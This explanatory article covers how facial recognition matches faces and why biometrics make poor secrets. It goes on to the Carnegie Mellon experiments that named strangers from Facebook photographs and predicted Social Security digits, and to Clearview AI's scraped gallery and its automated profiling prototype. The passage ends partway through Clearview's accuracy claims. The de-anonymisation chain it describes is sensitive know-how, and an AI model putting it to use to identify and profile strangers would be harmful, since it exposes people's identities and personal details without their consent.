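# Facial recognition from public photographs, and the limits of biometrics as secrets

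## How face matching works, and what a secret credential needs

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. It is used to unlock phones, check travellers against their passports at border gates, and search stored portraits for police suspects. The same software can compare a photograph taken in the street with photographs that people have put online under their own names. A stranger can therefore use someone's face to find their name, and then use the name to find their employer or home town.

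Banks, phone makers and governments also accept a face or a fingerprint as proof of identity instead of a password. A password works because other people do not know it. But people show their faces in public and leave fingerprints on objects such as drinking glasses, so anyone who wants to copy either can easily find a source.

Much of what the public knows about this software's accuracy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Developers anywhere in the world can submit an algorithm for free. NIST runs each one as a black box on photographs the developers never see. Hom, Grother and Ngan described this design in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (2025).

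### From photograph to score

Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, diagrammed the steps of face matching in a talk called *Face Recognition*. Software detects and aligns the face, computes a face template, compares it with another template and checks the resulting score against a threshold.

Detection means scanning the picture for regions that have the pattern of a face and drawing a box around each. It can go wrong when a picture contains other images of faces. NIST (2021) corrected its results for test pictures that included tattoos of faces, faces printed on tee shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject, and the correction lowered every tested algorithm's miss rate.

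To align the face, the software finds landmarks such as the centres of the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and crops the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions. This removes differences caused by a tilted head or a distant camera, but it cannot restore the half of a face that was turned away.

A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose weights come from training, turns the aligned picture into the face template, also called a faceprint or an embedding. The template is a list of numbers, often 512 of them. No single number stands for a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Together, the numbers define an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and two photographs of one person should give arrows that point in nearly the same direction.

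The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For templates a and b with n numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both arrows have length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For example, the two-number templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. With real templates the sum has a few hundred terms, and an ordinary computer can make a million comparisons in well under a second.

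Many developers convert the cosine to their own scale or use a different measure. The example score in Grother's diagram is 3.142, which is above the maximum cosine of 1. A score from one product therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another product's threshold.

The operator can set a threshold for the scores and have the system report a match whenever a score reaches it. Alternatively, the operator can skip the threshold and have a person look through a ranked list of, say, the 20 most similar faces.

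### Why the software can match people it was never trained on

To train the network, a developer gathers a large collection of photographs with several pictures of each person, labelled so that the training program can tell which pictures belong together. One common method takes three photographs at a time: an anchor, a second picture of the same person, and a picture of somebody else. The program computes the three templates and then a penalty:

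penalty = max(0, s(anchor, other) − s(anchor, same) + m)

Here s is the similarity score and m is a margin that the developer chooses. Suppose the margin is 0.3, the two pictures of one person score 0.55 and the pictures of different people score 0.40. The penalty is 0.40 − 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.15, and the program adjusts every weight in the network slightly to reduce it. Once the same-person score has risen to 0.75 and the other has fallen to 0.10, the penalty is zero and this trio causes no further adjustment. Over millions of trios, these adjustments raise the similarity scores for photographs of the same person and lower them for photographs of different people.

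Another common method gives each person in the training set a reference direction and adds a penalty when a template points away from its own person's direction and towards someone else's. After training, the developer discards the reference directions and keeps the network.

With either method, the finished network contains no list of people to recognise. The same weights have to work for every face in the collection, so a rule that suited one face and failed on the others would raise the total penalty. The network therefore learns to respond to features that differ between people but remain stable when a person smiles, ages or stands in different lighting. Strangers' faces have those features too, so the network can also produce useful templates for people who were not in the training collection. Templates are less reliable for kinds of face and picture that were scarce in training, which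 is one reason error rates differ between demographic groups.

To add someone to a gallery, an operator runs one photograph of them through the network and stores the result. The network does not have to be retrained, and the person does not have to take part or know about it.

### Verification, identification and their errors

Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. In Grother's example, a customer scans an identity card with a phone and takes a live picture, and the software compares it with the portrait on the card. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025 require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better where a biometric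 helps someone log in, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

Identification is a one-to-many search for who an unknown person is. The probe is the photograph of that person, and the system compares its template with every template in the gallery. Because one search involves many comparisons, NIST counts errors per search and uses different names for them:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that nevertheless return one or more candidates at or above the threshold. It depends on the size of the gallery, N, and the threshold, T.
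- The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return the right person. It depends on N and T, and also on R, the number of candidates that the operator examines.

A ranked list corresponds to a threshold of zero, and NIST calls that use "investigation". Every search returns candidates, even when the person sought is not in the gallery. The false positive identification rate is therefore no help, and only the person reading the list can reject wrong candidates.

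Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. For this reason, NIST calls a single figure such as a hit rate inadequate in a report card on fingerprint search software, and plots one error rate against the other across all thresholds. A claim that a system is "99.9% accurate" is hard to interpret without the other error rate, the size of the gallery and the kind of photograph.

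### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

Take a false match rate, f, of one in a million, and assume that the comparisons are independent of each other. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, each of the N comparisons has a chance of 1 − f of correctly finding no match. The chance of at least one false match in the whole search is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

The expected number of false matches is N × f. The last column of the table, found by solving this formula for f, gives the false match rate that would keep the chance of any false match to about 0.1%.

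| Gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Rate needed for a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 faces | 0.001 | 0.1% | one in a million |
| 1 million faces | 1 | 63% | one in a billion |
| 1 billion faces | 1,000 | practically certain | one in a trillion |

A setting that would be very strict for unlocking a phone thus produces about a thousand false matches in a search of a billion faces. At NIST's login standard of one false match in 10,000, the same search would produce 100,000.

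Treating false matches as independent is a simplification. Siblings resemble each other, twins so closely that NIST runs a separate test for them, and some faces resemble a great many others. The expected count of 1,000 still holds, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. The 63% would be lower in practice, since false matches would cluster in the searches for people with many lookalikes, whose own risk is well above the average.

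Operators of large galleries respond by raising the threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's account of the March 2023 results, gives a false positive identification rate of 0.3% for the tests with a threshold, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million police portraits. If comparisons are independent, the threshold for that gallery corresponds to a false match rate of about one in four billion per comparison. ROC, another developer, argued in slides for a 2025 NIST conference that even the one-to-one tests should move to false match rates of one in ten million and one in a hundred million, but conceded that this would take a great deal of data. In March 2026 the default rate in the one-to-one test was still one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

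Raising the threshold can cause more missed matches, because a true pair whose score cleared the old threshold may fall short of the new one. When the gallery grew from 1.6 million police portraits to 12 million, with false positives held at 0.3%, the miss rate of Neurotechnology's algorithm rose from 0.26% to 0.65%. The best entrant's rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. A strong algorithm scores most true pairs so far above the threshold that raising it loses few of them.

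### Results of the US tests

NIST updates its one-to-many test continually. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier to governments, announced it had come first in every police-portrait category of the latest round, including the gallery of 12 million. It also said it had cut errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but no error rates.

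For the July 2024 round, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives miss rates of 0.10% for SenseTime, 0.11% for Innovatrics, 0.12% for IDEMIA and 0.15% for NEC, all at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. Leading products therefore missed only one or two people in a thousand two years before IDEMIA's announcement. ID Tech, a trade publication, credits most of the past decade's gain to deep convolutional neural networks, which pass small trained filters over an image and cope much better with poor light and turned heads than earlier methods did. As an example of the progress, Liguori's (2026) summary of Grother's talk, in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, reports that the software missed John Lennon in 2014 and matched him in 2025.

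ID Tech describes NEC's result as identifying individuals correctly 99.85% of the time. That holds only for searches where the person is in the gallery, and in many uses most people are not. Suppose a system with a miss rate of 0.15% and a false positive identification rate of 0.1% runs 100,000 searches, and only 100 of them are for people in the gallery. It finds nearly all of those 100, but it also raises about 100 false alarms among the other 99,900. About half of its alerts therefore point to the wrong person, because so few of the searches are for people in the gallery.

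The photographs matter at least as much as the algorithm. The miss rates below are from March 2023, as Neurotechnology reported them. The leading algorithms have improved since, but the rates differ clearly between kinds of picture. The threshold columns give miss rates at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. In the ranked-list columns, a search is a miss if the right person is not ranked first.

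| Type of comparison | Best entrant, threshold | Best entrant, ranked list | Neurotechnology, threshold | Neurotechnology, ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police portraits, gallery of 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.65% | 0.13% |
| Visa portrait and border photograph | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.72% | 0.14% |
| Police portrait and webcam picture | 0.65% | 0.54% | 1.82% | 0.77% |
| Border photographs ten or more years apart | 1.23% | 0.45% | 6.82% | 1.22% |
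| Visa portrait and kiosk picture | 4.77% | 3.87% | 24.12% | 5.10% |
| Police portrait and side view | 5.89% | 5.17% | 16.00% | 5.81% |

All the galleries below the first row held 1.6 million photographs. The police and visa portraits were taken in controlled settings, with the subject facing the camera. The webcam pictures are only 240 pixels square, with heavy compression and uneven light. The kiosks are immigration machines with a touchscreen and a fixed camera. The camera photographed people as they looked down at the display, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and cut off tall people's heads above the eyes. The best entrant's miss rate was about 40 times as high for kiosk pictures as for portraits.

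In the kiosk row, Neurotechnology's algorithm ranked the right person first in about 95% of searches, but missed almost a quarter with the high threshold applied. In many of those misses, the right face was the most similar one in the gallery but scored below the threshold. An investigator with a poor image is therefore tempted to drop the threshold and work from the list, which brings back the wrong candidates the threshold was meant to exclude.

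A street image can combine all the faults of the kiosk pictures. The camera may be high on a wall, the face small in the frame, and the person walking, half turned and perhaps wearing a hat. NIST evaluates such images separately, in what Hom and colleagues describe as one-to-many search on people who are not cooperating. The accuracy of portrait searches is a poor guide to accuracy on these images. But a street photograph taken with a recent phone two metres from someone's face can be sharper than any webcam or kiosk picture in the 2023 test, and a person with dozens of photographs online gives a search dozens of chances to find a similar pose.

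### What a secret credential needs

A credential is whatever a person presents to prove who they are. A good secret credential is one that other people do not know, that its owner can change, and that differs from one service to the next.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a password to be too strong and secret for an attacker to practically guess or discover. NIST states that biometric characteristics, by contrast, "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from an object or capture an iris with a high-resolution camera, and many such images are already online.

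A stricter match threshold does not stop someone who holds up a good photograph of the account's owner, because the photograph shows the right face and will score well at any threshold the owner can pass. The false match rate measures how often a stranger gets through by chance, without trying to impersonate the owner. NIST says it should not be relied on alone, partly because it leaves out deliberate impersonation. Defending against photographs requires a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor.

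When a secret leaks, the usual remedy is to change it. NIST tells services to force a password change when there is evidence that the password has been compromised. People cannot replace their faces on demand, and ageing usually changes a face too little to prevent a match. The best algorithm of 2023 failed to match only 1.23% of people across border photographs taken at least ten years apart, so a picture that leaks today will probably still match its owner in the 2030s. Template protection, which stores the biometric in a transformed form that an operator can cancel and reissue, is a partial solution, but NIST describes the supply of such products as limited.

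If a person uses a different secret for each service, a thief who steals one can't use it to get into the others. Careful people do this with passwords, and some login systems do it automatically. WebAuthn, a standard for logging in with a key held on a phone or a small device, uses a different secret for each website's domain name. With face recognition, a person uses the same face at the bank, the airport and the office door. Two companies with different software will store different templates of that face, but a copy of the face itself can fool both.

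Security questions, such as the name of a first school, failed for much the same reasons. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the agency withdrew them because the answers are often "private but not secret" and because people give the same answers on several sites. It also describes a storage problem that applies to faces. A website can store a password as a hash, a one-way scramble that matches only if the user types exactly the same characters again. But a person may answer "Central High" one day and "Central High School" the next, and a service that accepts both often has to store the answer in readable form. Two photographs of a face never produce exactly the same template either, so ordinary hashing doesn't work, and the system has to keep or recover data it can compare for similarity.

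A face can still be useful for logging in. NIST permits biometrics as one factor alongside a physical device, and recommends comparing them on the user's own device because a central store is more exposed to large-scale attacks. In a phone that works this way, the secret is a cryptographic key stored in the phone, and a face match only unlocks it. A thief needs both the phone and a way to pass the face check. The user can cancel the key if the phone goes missing, and each service can have its own key.

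A face alone does not reveal a name, either. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines a gallery as templates together with associated data, which may or may not include an identity. Its sample captions include "Bob on LinkedIn" and an unknown person seen in London on 7 July 2005. A probe that matches Bob's picture leads to a name and probably an employer, while one that matches the London picture leads to a place and a date. If no photograph of a person in the gallery carries a name, or links to a page that does, a search can establish only that two pictures show the same unknown person.

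## The Carnegie Mellon experiments that named strangers from Facebook photographs

By 2010 Facebook's members were uploading 2.5 billion photographs a month. The site required them to use their real names and made every member's main profile picture public. Face matching had also improved. In US government tests, the best software failed to match 54% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1997 and 0.3% in 2010, at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

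Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014), in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, combined these two developments in three experiments. They were the first to demonstrate, with measurements, that an outsider could name strangers from their faces using only public photographs and commercial software. They first presented the results on 4 August 2011 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where they worked.

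The experiments used PittPatt, face recognition software that former Carnegie Mellon researchers had developed and that has long been superseded. Acquisti (2012), in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Google bought the company a few days before the Black Hat talk and the product left the market. PittPatt was not a leading product even then. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, reported that its entry in NIST's 2010 test ranked the right person first in 62% of searches of 1.6 million police portraits, compared with 92% for the best entry.

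### Matching dating profiles to Facebook profiles

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to name members of a popular US dating site who lived in one North American city. The members used pseudonyms, and none of the profiles in the study gave a real name, address or phone number. The researchers found 5,818 profiles in the city and used the faces that PittPatt detected in 4,959 of them as probes.

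To build the gallery, the researchers used a search engine to find Facebook profiles connected with the same city, without logging in to Facebook. They collected names and main pictures from about 275,000 profiles. PittPatt detected no face in most of the pictures and several in some, for a total of 110,984 faces. The gallery was only a rough sample of the city's Facebook members, because it included some people who lived elsewhere and missed some residents.

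Matching the two sets took more than 500 million comparisons, which four rented processor cores finished in about 15 hours. PittPatt's scores ran from −1.5 to 20, and a score near the top usually meant that someone had posted the same picture on both sites.

The researchers then took the highest-scoring Facebook face for each dating profile. A ranked search always has a top candidate, so they had to check which candidates were right. The dating site's members had withheld their real names, so there was no list of correct answers to check against. The researchers instead recruited people to compare each pair of pictures by eye and grade it on a five-point scale, from definitely the same person to definitely not. At least five people graded each pair.

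At least two thirds of the graders called the pair a definite or likely match for 369 of the 5,818 profiles (6.3%). A simple majority did so for 610 profiles (10.5%). Acquisti gave the Senate the higher figure, about 10%.

The graders' agreement was modest. The researchers measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often graders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

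The graders' kappa was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. If chance alone would have made them agree 70% of the time, for example, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that they agreed 82% of the time. The researchers had already excluded graders who failed test pairs or departed too often from the majority, and the second exclusion tends to raise agreement.

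Many pairs were therefore hard to judge. With five graders, a majority takes three votes and a two-thirds rule takes four, so a pair with three votes would count under only the first rule. Agreement among the graders also does not prove that a match is right. PittPatt had picked each candidate from 110,984 faces because it resembled the probe, so even the wrong candidates were likely to be lookalikes, and a whole panel could mistake one for the same person. The figures of 6.3% and 10.5% are best read as estimates of the share of profiles that had a convincing candidate.

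Other features of the design probably lowered the count. The researchers had only one picture for each Facebook member, and they counted only PittPatt's top match. Some of the dating site's members had no Facebook account, or had one that the search missed. No software could have found those people in this gallery, so the experiment does not give PittPatt's miss rate.

### Photographing people on a campus

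For the second experiment, the researchers spent two weekdays inviting passers-by in the foyer of a college building to sit in front of a laptop. A 1.4-megapixel webcam took three pictures of each of the 93 participants, one from the front and two with the head turned slightly to the side. While each participant filled in a survey on a second laptop, PittPatt searched for their face.

The full gallery held 353,234 faces from 262,130 pictures, which the researchers collected from members of the college's Facebook network. Most of the 27,371 profiles provided only one picture. The other 3,765 averaged about 64 each and provided roughly nine tenths of the pictures.

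Three graders compared each participant's webcam pictures with the ten best candidates, and all three had to agree before the researchers counted a match. By this standard, PittPatt found 29 of the 93 people, or 31%. The search took an average of 2.9 seconds of computing time per person.

In the campus experiment, participants could check the results themselves. The third page of the survey showed them the best candidate matches, and a third of them recognised themselves. Because people know their own pictures, this result is much more reliable than the one from the dating site. The two are not directly comparable, though, since the live campus search used a smaller gallery.

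PittPatt could not have found everyone, because the gallery came from the college's Facebook network and 10% of the participants said they did not belong to it. Another 24% were unsure, and 65% were certain they belonged. Acquisti and colleagues estimated that PittPatt could have found at most about 89% of the participants, counting everyone who was unsure as a member. On that assumption, it found about 35% of the people it could have found. If none of the unsure participants were members, it could have found at most 65%, and it found almost half of those. Some members would also have been hard to find because PittPatt detected a face in only 43% of the main profile pictures.

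### Found through a friend's photograph

One participant told the researchers beforehand that his privacy settings would prevent them from finding him. PittPatt found him anyway, in a photograph uploaded to a friend's profile.

His settings controlled his own profile but not what his friends posted. People outside the college network, including those with no account at all, could also appear in a member's photograph, so the 89% ceiling was not strict. A match of this kind leads first to the friend's profile. Working out who is who in the picture takes a further step, though a caption or tag may settle it. The researchers had also designed a program that used data from the social network to estimate the person's name.

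Friends can also make a person easier to recognise. Acquisti described Klik, a phone app that suggested names for the faces in a user's photographs and asked the user to choose the right one. Each answer could improve the app's model of a face, even without that person's consent or knowledge. At the time, Facebook let users tag their contacts in photographs unless those contacts had opted out.

Facebook had made all main profile pictures public in 2009, but 47% of participants believed that they had not made theirs available to everyone on the site.

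### From a face to a Social Security number

A name often leads to more information about someone, so a face that leads to a name also leads to that information. Acquisti called this a "transitive property" of personal information. *Faces of Facebook* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2012), a set of slides for a webcast, shows the chain in five steps: an anonymous face, a matching face, a presumptive name, information available online, and sensitive information that someone can infer from it.

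The third experiment tested this chain on the 29 people PittPatt had found on campus. The researchers took names, interests, birth dates and home towns from their Facebook profiles. They used the birth data to predict the first five digits of each person's Social Security number, the nine-digit number that US employers, banks and government agencies use to keep track of people.

The prediction relied on how the government then issued Social Security numbers. According to the Social Security Administration, the first three digits reflected the state in the applicant's mailing address. Many Americans get a number soon after birth, so people born in the same state at about the same time tended to have similar ones. In 2009 Acquisti and Gross had published a program that learned these patterns from a public list of dead people's numbers and used them to estimate living people's numbers.

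Seven months after the campus experiment, the researchers emailed the 29 people and asked them to check the predictions, and 18 answered. The program had guessed the first five digits correctly within two attempts for three of the 18 (16.7%) and within four attempts for five (27.8%).

The success rate is very uncertain with only 18 people, and a standard 95% confidence interval for five successes runs from about 10% to 53%. But luck is not a plausible explanation, because two random guesses would be right only 0.0028% of the time, and the expected number of successes among 18 people would be about 0.0005.

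The researchers also listed five interests for each person from the Facebook profiles, and an average of 3.7 were correct. This mainly confirms that they had the right profiles. Before seeing the predictions, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how uncomfortable they would be if a stranger in the street could learn such things about them. The average was 5.1 for interests and 6.2 for Social Security numbers.

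PittPatt matched 29 of the 93 people who sat down at the webcam, and the program predicted the digits for five of the 18 who answered. If the people who did not answer resembled those who did, the whole chain worked for about 9% of participants (0.31 × 0.28 ≈ 0.09).

A wrong match early in the chain can do more harm than no match, because the later steps then attach another person's details to the face. The researchers avoided this in the experiment by following up only people whose match they had confirmed. Their demonstration phone app had no such safeguard. It photographed a face, accepted the top-ranked match, looked up the presumed name in commercial people-search services and displayed a predicted Social Security number over the picture. If several people had the same name, the app chose one who lived in the state where the phone was. Acquisti said that the team did not intend to release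 the app.

Some observers had already doubted that predicting the numbers mattered much. Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data* quoted a government spokesman who called it "a dramatic exaggeration" to suggest that Acquisti had cracked a code. Schneier (2009), in *Social Security Numbers are Not Random*, argued that the numbers were not secret anyway, and that a thief who wanted a million of them would be much more likely to break into a database. This is a good objection about bulk theft, but it applies less well to someone interested in one particular stranger.

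The government began assigning new Social Security numbers at random on 25 June 2011, about six weeks before the Black Hat talk, so the method does not work on anyone who got a number after that date. Older numbers still follow the old pattern. The Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* also explains that some victims of identity theft can get a new number, whereas no agency can replace a face. Besides Social Security numbers, Acquisti and colleagues listed credit scores and political and sexual orientation as information that a name can lead to.

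### Which limits have loosened

Acquisti and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The photographs were frontal and well lit, the people came from one city and one college, and a search could succeed only if a named picture of the person was available. Acquisti told the Senate that such hurdles were "transient, not systemic", and he has mostly been right.

Computing time was the first limit to disappear. In 2012 he estimated that comparing one face with pictures of 280 million US residents would take over four hours on the hardware from the experiments. By 2014 the largest machine Amazon rented out could have finished the dating-site comparison in less than 30 minutes instead of 15 hours. PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone, now advertises on its home page that it returns results from across the web in under five seconds.

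Searches are also no longer limited to small communities. In NIST's 2010 test, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 8% of searches of 1.6 million portraits. By 2023, the best algorithm failed in about 0.1% of searches, even with a gallery of 12 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, found that enlarging the gallery to that size raised miss rates much less than letting up to 18 years pass between the two photographs. Lookalikes remain a problem in large galleries.

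Pose and image quality still matter, though less than they did. In 2010 commercial products could not match a side view with a frontal portrait. By 2021 a few algorithms did so almost as accurately as the best 2010 algorithms had matched one frontal picture with another. Pictures like those from the immigration kiosks remained much harder to match.

Named photographs were already plentiful at the time of the experiments. Acquisti and colleagues sampled 1,906 Facebook pictures and found exactly one face in 46% of them. Facebook had about 800 million users, and the researchers estimated that 90% used their real names, which implies about 330 million publicly visible named faces. They expected copyright and websites' terms of service to limit bulk copying, but companies such as Clearview AI have since built galleries from across the web. The later steps of the chain are also becoming automatic.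 Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (September 2026) that Clearview was testing a tool that adds possible addresses, employers and associates to a face match.

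## Clearview AI, a face search engine for police

Clearview AI is a New York company that sells police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces from billions of photographs the company has copied from the web, each with a link to its source. Clearview now claims to have more than 70 billion images, while Acquisti and colleagues searched 353,234 faces from one college's Facebook network in their campus experiment.

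### How the service works

The most detailed public description of Clearview's service is in the First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a ruling on whether Britain's data protection regulator had power over the company. A higher tribunal has since overturned the legal conclusion, but the description is still useful. It relies largely on evidence from Clearview's general counsel and describes the service as it was in late 2022.

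Clearview builds its gallery by scraping, using automated programs that visit websites and copy the pictures they find. These programs don't get around passwords or privacy settings. Clearview's own general crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that a website can use to turn away automated visitors, but its contractors' programs ignore it.

The programs save each picture's web address along with any caption or title. If the picture comes from a social media profile, they also save a link to the profile, the name on it and its description. Clearview said in January 2022 that only 2% of the pictures included a record of the camera's location.

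Clearview then discards the pictures without faces and computes a template for each face in the rest. Its lawyer, Ekeland (2020), told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the software uses "512-points on an image", which probably means each template is a list of 512 numbers. The company keeps the photographs, the templates and the web addresses in separate databases, and a shared identifier connects them.

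Comparing a probe with 70 billion templates one by one would take about 36 trillion multiplications, or 512 for each template. Clearview avoids much of this work by storing similar templates near each other, so it can search mainly the part of the gallery that resembles the probe. Shortcuts of this kind are generally much faster, but they can miss a true match just outside the area searched.

The officer sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness, and an amber circle marks a weaker one. The software gives no percentage and does not indicate that two pictures show the same person. If no face in the gallery reaches the similarity threshold, it returns no results.

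This is retrospective facial recognition. Hoan Ton-That, who co-founded Clearview in 2017 and was its chief executive until early 2025, told US senators in a written statement that police use it after the fact and not in real time. However, the tribunal described an alert that tells a client when a new picture in the gallery matches an earlier probe, but few clients used it.

### From a matching picture to a name

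The link matters as much as the match because the source page usually supplies the name. Ekeland gave the example of a search with a Rembrandt self-portrait in a California museum. An early version of the app returned 325 matching pictures and labelled none of them as Rembrandt. The user had to follow the links to learn who he was.

The First-tier Tribunal listed what clients could work out from the pictures and their source pages, including a person's name, partner, children, job, associates and home area, and whether the police had ever arrested them.

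An officer can also use a source page to check a match, for instance by looking for a tattoo in other photographs or finding out where the person lived at the time of the crime. But the page may give the name of someone else in the picture, or it may belong to a lookalike. Clearview therefore tells officers in its code of conduct to treat results as leads and confirm identities by other means.

Ekeland told the House committee that Clearview does not intentionally collect names and that its app does not match names to photographs. The tribunal's account supports his claim about matching, since the officer matches the name to the photograph. His claim about collecting names is hard to reconcile with programs that save the name on a social media profile, unless Clearview changed them after 2020.

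### The growth of the gallery

The New York Times exposed Clearview AI in January 2020. A few months earlier, the company's gallery held about 2.8 billion images, according to an accuracy report that Ekeland (2020) sent to Senator Edward Markey.

In October 2021, Ton-That said Clearview's database held more than 10 billion images, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI says deblur, mask removal tools aid police surveillance*. Clearview announced 20 billion in March 2022, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022). In 2023, Ton-That told the BBC that the total had passed 30 billion, The Decoder reported. It passed 40 billion that November, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*.

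Ton-That put the database at 50 billion images in a June 2024 email, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Forbes reported 60 billion in February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. The company now claims more than 70 billion, according to the trade site's 2026 profile, *Clearview AI*.

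None of these figures comes from an independent count. In 2022 the tribunal also received an estimate that the gallery was growing by 75 million images a day. At that rate it would have gained more than 100 billion images by September 2026, but the claimed total rose by only about 50 billion. So either growth has slowed or the estimate was too high.

The number of images also does not show how many people are searchable, because some people appear in thousands of images and others in none. Seventy billion images would average more than eight for every person alive. Clearview does not know how many people are in its database, according to ID Tech Wire's *Clearview Doesn't Know How Many Individuals Are in Its Database*.

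### Who uses it

Clearview originally sold its service to businesses as well as police, as Fortune reported in March 2020. That May, the company decided to cut off everyone except government agencies and their contractors, and a 2022 legal settlement further restricted private access.

The Star's *Facial recognition company Clearview AI seeks first big deals, discloses research chief* (2022) reports that Ton-That told Reuters many of Clearview's 3,100 US law enforcement clients were trialling its software. IAPP's March 2022 item, a month later, nevertheless stated that the 3,100 had purchased it.

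Several US federal agencies use Clearview as of 2026. Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement in February to use it for "tactical targeting" and for analysing networks (ID Tech Wire, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting*, 2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which arrests and deports immigrants, already had a $9.2 million contract.

The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a much smaller customer, published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau's records show Clearview was already operational there months earlier.

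Public safety officers at Nashville International Airport have used Clearview since May 2020. An airport authority spokesperson confirmed this to Pipitone for the September 2026 article *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*.

Clearview also has foreign clients. By November 2023, 18 Ukrainian government agencies had used it in the war with Russia. The tribunal said Clearview also had clients in Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. *Clearview AI founder Hoan Ton-That on weathering a global regulatory storm* (Swift, 2024) reported that British agencies made 721 searches in a trial that ended in March 2020, but that Ton-That has ruled out returning to Britain, the EU, Canada or Australia.

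### A prototype that researches the person

In September 2026 WIRED revealed that Clearview was testing a tool called InquiryIQ, which starts automated research from a face match. Traces of the tool were in files that Clearview's login page sent to every visitor's browser, even before they signed in. *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings in Russian.

The investigator starts with an ordinary Clearview search and selects the useful results. They can add the person's age, sex, race, and hair and eye colour to guide the next searches. The program then searches the web, opens pages and runs face recognition on the photographs it finds. It arranges the results in a "Candidate Graph", a diagram of possible identities and the connections between them. A person's entry can include likely addresses, phone numbers, employers, aliases, associates, social media accounts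 and arrests.

The files contained thousands of lines of code for the user interface but none of the software on Clearview's servers, so they do not show how well the tool works. Clearview's developers had tried language models from Elon Musk's company xAI and from Amazon's Bedrock service. Amos Kyler, the head of Clearview, said that the menu of models was for internal comparison and that police had never used InquiryIQ. The company had not decided whether any model was suitable, and it was not preparing the prototype for release in its current form.

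Lacsina reported that Clearview calls the tool an "analyst assistant" that would spare investigators repetitive work. Clearview also argues that automated research could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found each fact. That would improve on an officer's undocumented browsing if the tool logged every step.

Errors are the main technical concern. Suppose a profile contains five facts, and each has a 95% chance of belonging to the right person. If the errors are independent, the whole profile is correct only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A wrong first match is harder to notice, as in the Carnegie Mellon chain, because the later facts may all describe the same wrong person and so be consistent. The prototype warns users that accounts and arrest records may be wrong. It also requires officers to confirm that they have checked a result independently before adding it to a profile,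 but an officer in a hurry can confirm this without checking.

Privacy experts also worry about how quickly police can search. Researching a stranger by hand can take days, so police tend to do it only for people who matter to a case. A tool that takes minutes would make it practical to research many more people.

InquiryIQ is also hard to reconcile with Clearview's legal arguments. The company told the British tribunal that its clients, not its software, draw conclusions about people. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported in October that the company still argues in the UK case that its technology does not monitor behaviour. A tool that lists someone's associates and employers would shift much of the work of drawing conclusions from the client to the software.

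### What the accuracy tests measured

Clearview's claim to be "100% accurate" comes from the October 2019 report that Ekeland sent to Markey. A panel of a former chief judge of New York State, a computer scientist and a policy writer searched for 834 US legislators and checked the two highest-ranked results for each. All of these results showed the right person.

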